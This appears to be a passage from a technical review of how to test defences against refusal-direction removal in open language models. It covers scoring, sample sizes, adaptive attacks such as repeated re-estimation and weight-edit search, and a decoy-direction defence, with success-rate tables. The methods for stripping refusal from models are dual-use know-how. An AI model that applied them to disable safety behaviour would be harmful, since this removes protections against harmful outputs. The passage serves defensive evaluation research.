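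5. Choose the damage again with the earlier damage still in place, repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, and report the worst round.

Steps 4 and 5 are adaptive tests, because the damage depends on the network under test.

Good performance on the kind of damage used in training shows only that the network can apply what it learned to new examples. Changing the strength of the damage can reveal a weakness. Doubling the chip noise, for example, widened the gap between two adapted versions of Phi-3 to 20.6 points. Changing the kind of damage or attack can reveal more. *Centered Ablation* (2026) amplified refusal in Gemma-2-9B and tried four new styles of disguised request. Three styles succeeded at most 16% of the time, but the fourth succeeded 54% to 69% of the time, which an average over all four would have hidden.

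Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal against refusal directions obtained in five ways. They took one direction from the original model, recomputed one on the trained model, and derived one from the boundary between harmful and harmless activations. The other two methods each find several distinct refusal directions. They conclude that the defence holds up even against several directions, although on Llama2-7B the recomputed direction weakened it far more than the original model's direction did.

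Repeating the estimate can reveal backups that are inactive in the intact model and so don't show up in its average activations. Many evaluations use a simpler test. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026), for example, validates its defence with the conventional removal of one direction. Developers also choose their own tests, so *INSEP* lists the attacks used in each earlier defence's paper.

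### What to score

A low attack success rate can mean that a model refuses harmful requests, refuses everything or can no longer write. The tester therefore also needs to measure ordinary ability, the quality of written answers and over-refusal at every step. The tester should take all of these measurements on the intact model too.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is not enough to show that a model still works after training, because it may no longer write usable replies. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, applied latent adversarial training to Yi-1.5-9B. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 71.3%. But its written answers scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, where another model marks conversations from 1 to 10, and it answered only 0.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

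*Centered Ablation* separates these failures by calculating the success rate from fluent answers only and reporting the share of collapsed answers alongside it. It treats a setting as unusable if at least 10% of answers collapse. The judge should also read the whole answer. Muhamed and colleagues found that some edited models began with "Sure" but refused mid-sentence, so a judge that read only the opening could count a refusal as compliance.

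### How many requests a test needs

In Coalson and Hong's tests, the original Llama2-7B gave harmful answers to 2 of 200 undisguised requests. The measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be higher. They calculate a 95% Wilson interval, which for a measured rate p on n requests is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.01 and n = 200, this gives (0.0196 ± 0.0168)/1.0192, or about 0.3% to 3.6%. Even with no failures in 200 requests, the upper limit is 1.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,800 requests with no failures.

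This affects the result for fail-closed alignment, where removing all ten training directions raised Llama3-8B's success rate from 0% to 1%. The two intervals overlap, so the rise could be due to chance. The 17% rate under a fresh direction is clearly higher, with an interval of about 12% to 23%.

The interval also covers only one attempt per request, but an attacker can try many random variations of the same request. The fail-closed Llama2-7B gave no harmful answers to the 200 undisguised requests. After up to 7,200 variations, however, Coalson and Hong measured an attack success rate of 14%, compared with 98% for the original model.

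### Four defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Muhamed and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, put several trained defences through harder tests than their developers had used. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct they used publicly released versions of the defended models. The comparison includes ReFAT, which trains with the refusal direction removed, latent adversarial training, which trains with harmful changes found by search, and two others:

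- Circuit Breakers trains the model so that harmful requests push its activations into unrelated states, from which it cannot continue a harmful answer.
- RepBend adds further penalties to this approach, which reshape the activations on harmful requests and preserve those on harmless ones.

Standard removal measures a direction once on the defended model and deletes it at every layer. Repeated re-estimation measures the direction again for up to eight rounds. An automated search tries to find weight edits that stop the model from refusing, and the table gives the most successful of 200 attempts. The last column shows how often the intact model fully answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

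| Defence | Standard removal | Repeated re-estimation, worst round | Search over weight edits | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 73% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |

All four defences look strong under standard removal. Under the weight-edit search, ReFAT and latent adversarial training did little better than no defence, while RepBend remained effective. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend's training spreads refusal over many weights, which would make refusal harder to remove. But RepBend failed more than half the time under repeated re-estimation.

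The columns are not fully comparable because the figures for standard removal and weight edits average three automated judges, while those for repeated re-estimation come from one. This is why the undefended model scores only 73% under repeated re-estimation. With that same judge, ReFAT's score rose from 3% after one round to 60% in its worst round.

The result for latent adversarial training is also hard to reconcile with other tests. When Coalson and Hong removed one direction from Llama3-8B trained this way, the attack succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 6.8% here. Their model answered 60% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 20.8% here. The teams counted refusals differently, but the attack success rate here is probably low partly because the model refuses most requests that sound dangerous.

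### Eight rounds of removal

The next table shows the success rate and answer quality in each round. Round 0 is the intact model.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, success (%) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 60 | 46 |
| ReFAT, quality | 7.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| RepBend, success (%) | 0 | 4 | 20 | 21 | 28 | 43 | 56 | 58 | 42 |
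| RepBend, quality | 7.7 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Circuit Breakers, success (%) | 32 | 0 | 32 | 75 | 72 | 69 | 66 | 63 | 65 |
| Circuit Breakers, quality | 7.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

The attack's success rate against ReFAT was 9% after six rounds of removal and 60% after the seventh, so a test that stopped at six would have missed the collapse. The small Llama model failed just as suddenly when it lost a fourth unit. But more removal does not always help the attacker. Against the undefended model, the success rate fell from 73% in the first round to 34% in the fourth before rising again, so the last round does not necessarily have the highest rate.

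The first removal also lowered the quality of all three models' answers, most severely for ReFAT. The low attack success rates under standard removal therefore probably reflect some broken answers as well as refusals. From the second round, RepBend's and Circuit Breakers' answers were well written again, and more of them were harmful. ReFAT's answer quality never rose above 4.4 after the first removal, so an attacker who reached a 60% success rate would have a badly damaged model.

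ReFAT is still vulnerable to the weight-edit search, which reached 85.3%. Muhamed and colleagues mark edits that greatly change a model's ordinary output, and they did not mark this one. A tester who tried only repeated removal, which works poorly against ReFAT, would have missed this easier attack.

### Results on other models

The ranking on Llama-3 did not hold for other models. Muhamed and colleagues retrained each defence on five other models and measured these success rates under standard removal.

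| Model | No defence | ReFAT | RepBend | Latent adversarial training | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 8.4% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 57.6% | 81.0% | 4.2% | 35.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 52.9% | 13.3% | 59.2% | 6.5% |

Circuit Breakers, the best of the four on Llama-3, gave Gemma-2-9B almost no protection, and RepBend gave Mistral-7B almost none. Latent adversarial training appears perfect on three models, but its Yi and Qwen3 versions answered at most 0.4% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous and wrote very poor replies. The Gemma-2-9B version kept its answer quality but answered only 51.2% of those requests, down from 80.4%.

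The zeros for Yi-1.5-9B came from a model that had become less safe in normal use. With nothing removed, the original Yi gave harmful answers to 27.0% of direct requests, and the Circuit Breakers version did so for 50.3%. Testing only the damaged model would have missed this increase and suggested complete protection.

### Decoy Direction Optimization

Muhamed and colleagues propose a defence of their own, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which misleads the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. DDO edits a few MLP units so that harmful requests also produce a large signal in an unrelated direction, a decoy, which then dominates the difference in average activations that standard removal relies on. The method works as follows:

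1. Estimate the refusal direction at each layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests.
2. In a range of layers, choose the MLP unit with the smallest output weights, whose loss should affect the model least.
3. Make that unit respond to the refusal direction and write a decoy at right angles to it.
4. Adjust the decoy directions by gradient descent, with the model's other weights frozen. The loss rewards refusing harmful requests from the first word, leaving harmless answers unchanged, and giving the same output after a simulated removal.

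The decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal when that signal is strong, so tripling the signal makes the decoy about nine times as large. This scaling keeps the decoy small on most harmless requests.

Suppose refusal adds (1, 0) to the activations on harmful requests and the decoy adds (0, 10). The attacker measures a difference of (1, 10), which points along the unit vector (0.1, 0.995). If a later layer writes the refusal signal (1, 0) again without the decoy, removing the measured direction leaves (0.99, −0.1), which keeps almost all of the refusal signal.

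A large decoy is not enough by itself, because the refusal signal must also appear somewhere in a different proportion to the decoy. Removing the same direction from (1, 10) leaves (0, 0), which deletes refusal together with the decoy. This requirement may explain why random decoys at right angles to refusal lowered the success rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%, whereas optimized ones lowered it to 1.8%. Leaving the simulated removal out of the loss raised the latter rate to 43.2%.

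Muhamed and colleagues prove that a strong decoy limits the overlap between the measured direction and the refusal direction. In the example, the overlap is 1 divided by the length of (1, 10), or about 0.1. The proof covers only one fixed measurement, so the limit may not hold once the attacker measures again.

Adding different decoys can occupy an attacker for longer, but makes each one weaker. With a total strength of 10, four equal decoys have a strength of 10/√4 = 5 each, and sixteen have 2.5 each. The version with one edited unit per layer gave the 1.8% under standard removal and 18.0% under the weight-edit search. A version with eight groups of units, each responding to a slightly different direction, gave 0.1% under standard removal but 65% in the worst round of repeated re-estimation. A separately tuned variant reached 75%.

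The comparison changes if an attack must also leave the model useful to succeed. Muhamed and colleagues define a success rate that counts an attack only if the model's quality stays above a chosen threshold. The table shows this rate for their eight-round measurements, where the attacker may also choose to use the intact model.

| Lowest acceptable quality | No defence | ReFAT | RepBend | Circuit Breakers | DDO, eight groups |
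|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 60% | 58% | 75% | 65% |
| 6 | 73% | 0% | 58% | 75% | 65% |
| 7 | 73% | 0% | 43% | 75% | 28% |

DDO therefore delays a successful attack and increases the loss of quality that comes with it. But the differences between 58%, 60% and 65% are too small to rank the defences. If each round used 100 requests, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the intervals are about 48% to 67% for the 58% result and 55% to 74% for the 65% result.

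After DDO, the model still depends on its original refusal mechanism and has no backup for it, so the protection lasts only until an attacker finds that mechanism. The tests assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the edit. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 5% in one experiment and 39% in another, for removing sixteen directions at once from a version with a single group of units.

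### How far to trust the comparison

DDO's developers ran the comparison, and some of their choices favoured DDO. They tried three to five settings for each rival and 30 for DDO on the five other models. They chose each rival's setting only by its success rate under standard removal, which rewards a model that refuses everything. For DDO, they also limited the loss of harmless answers where they could. Choosing the rivals' settings this way may partly explain the extreme refusals of latent adversarial training on Yi and Qwen3. However, they gave extra training to the rivals that did worst, and they report that RepBend beat DDO under both of the harder tests on Llama-3.

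DDO's own results on the other models, at most 8.0% under standard removal, also need an independent check. With nothing removed, the edited Mistral-7B refused only 18% of harmful requests by a keyword count, down from 58%, yet the judges rated just 5.7% of its answers to direct requests as harmful. Most of the answers seem to have been neither ordinary refusals nor harmful, though the two tests may have used different requests. Someone would have to read the answers to find out what they were. The MMLU and quality scores of the edited Mistral-7B and GLM-4-9B also match those of the original models to the last digit, which is unusual for separate measurements.

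This comparison did not include fail-closed alignment, and Coalson and Hong report neither repeated re-estimation nor a search over weight edits. Fail-closed training resembles repeated re-estimation because each round adds a new direction to those already removed, so a fail-closed model might do well on that test. But eight rounds could be too few for a model trained through ten. A fair test would continue well beyond ten rounds and measure answer quality in each.

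### False successes

Each row of the table describes a way in which a defence can appear to work, and a sign that reveals it.

| False success | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses everything | It also refuses harmless requests | Latent adversarial training on Yi-1.5-9B answered 0.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| The output collapses | Answer quality falls sharply under the same damage | ReFAT's quality fell from 7.4 to 2.5 after one removal |
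| The measured direction is no longer the one in use | The success rate jumps when the tester measures again on the damaged model | DDO with eight groups rose from 0% in the first round to 65% in the fifth |
| The test repeats the training damage | A fresh direction does much more harm than the training directions | Fail-closed Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to 1% of requests without its ten training directions and 17% without one fresh direction |
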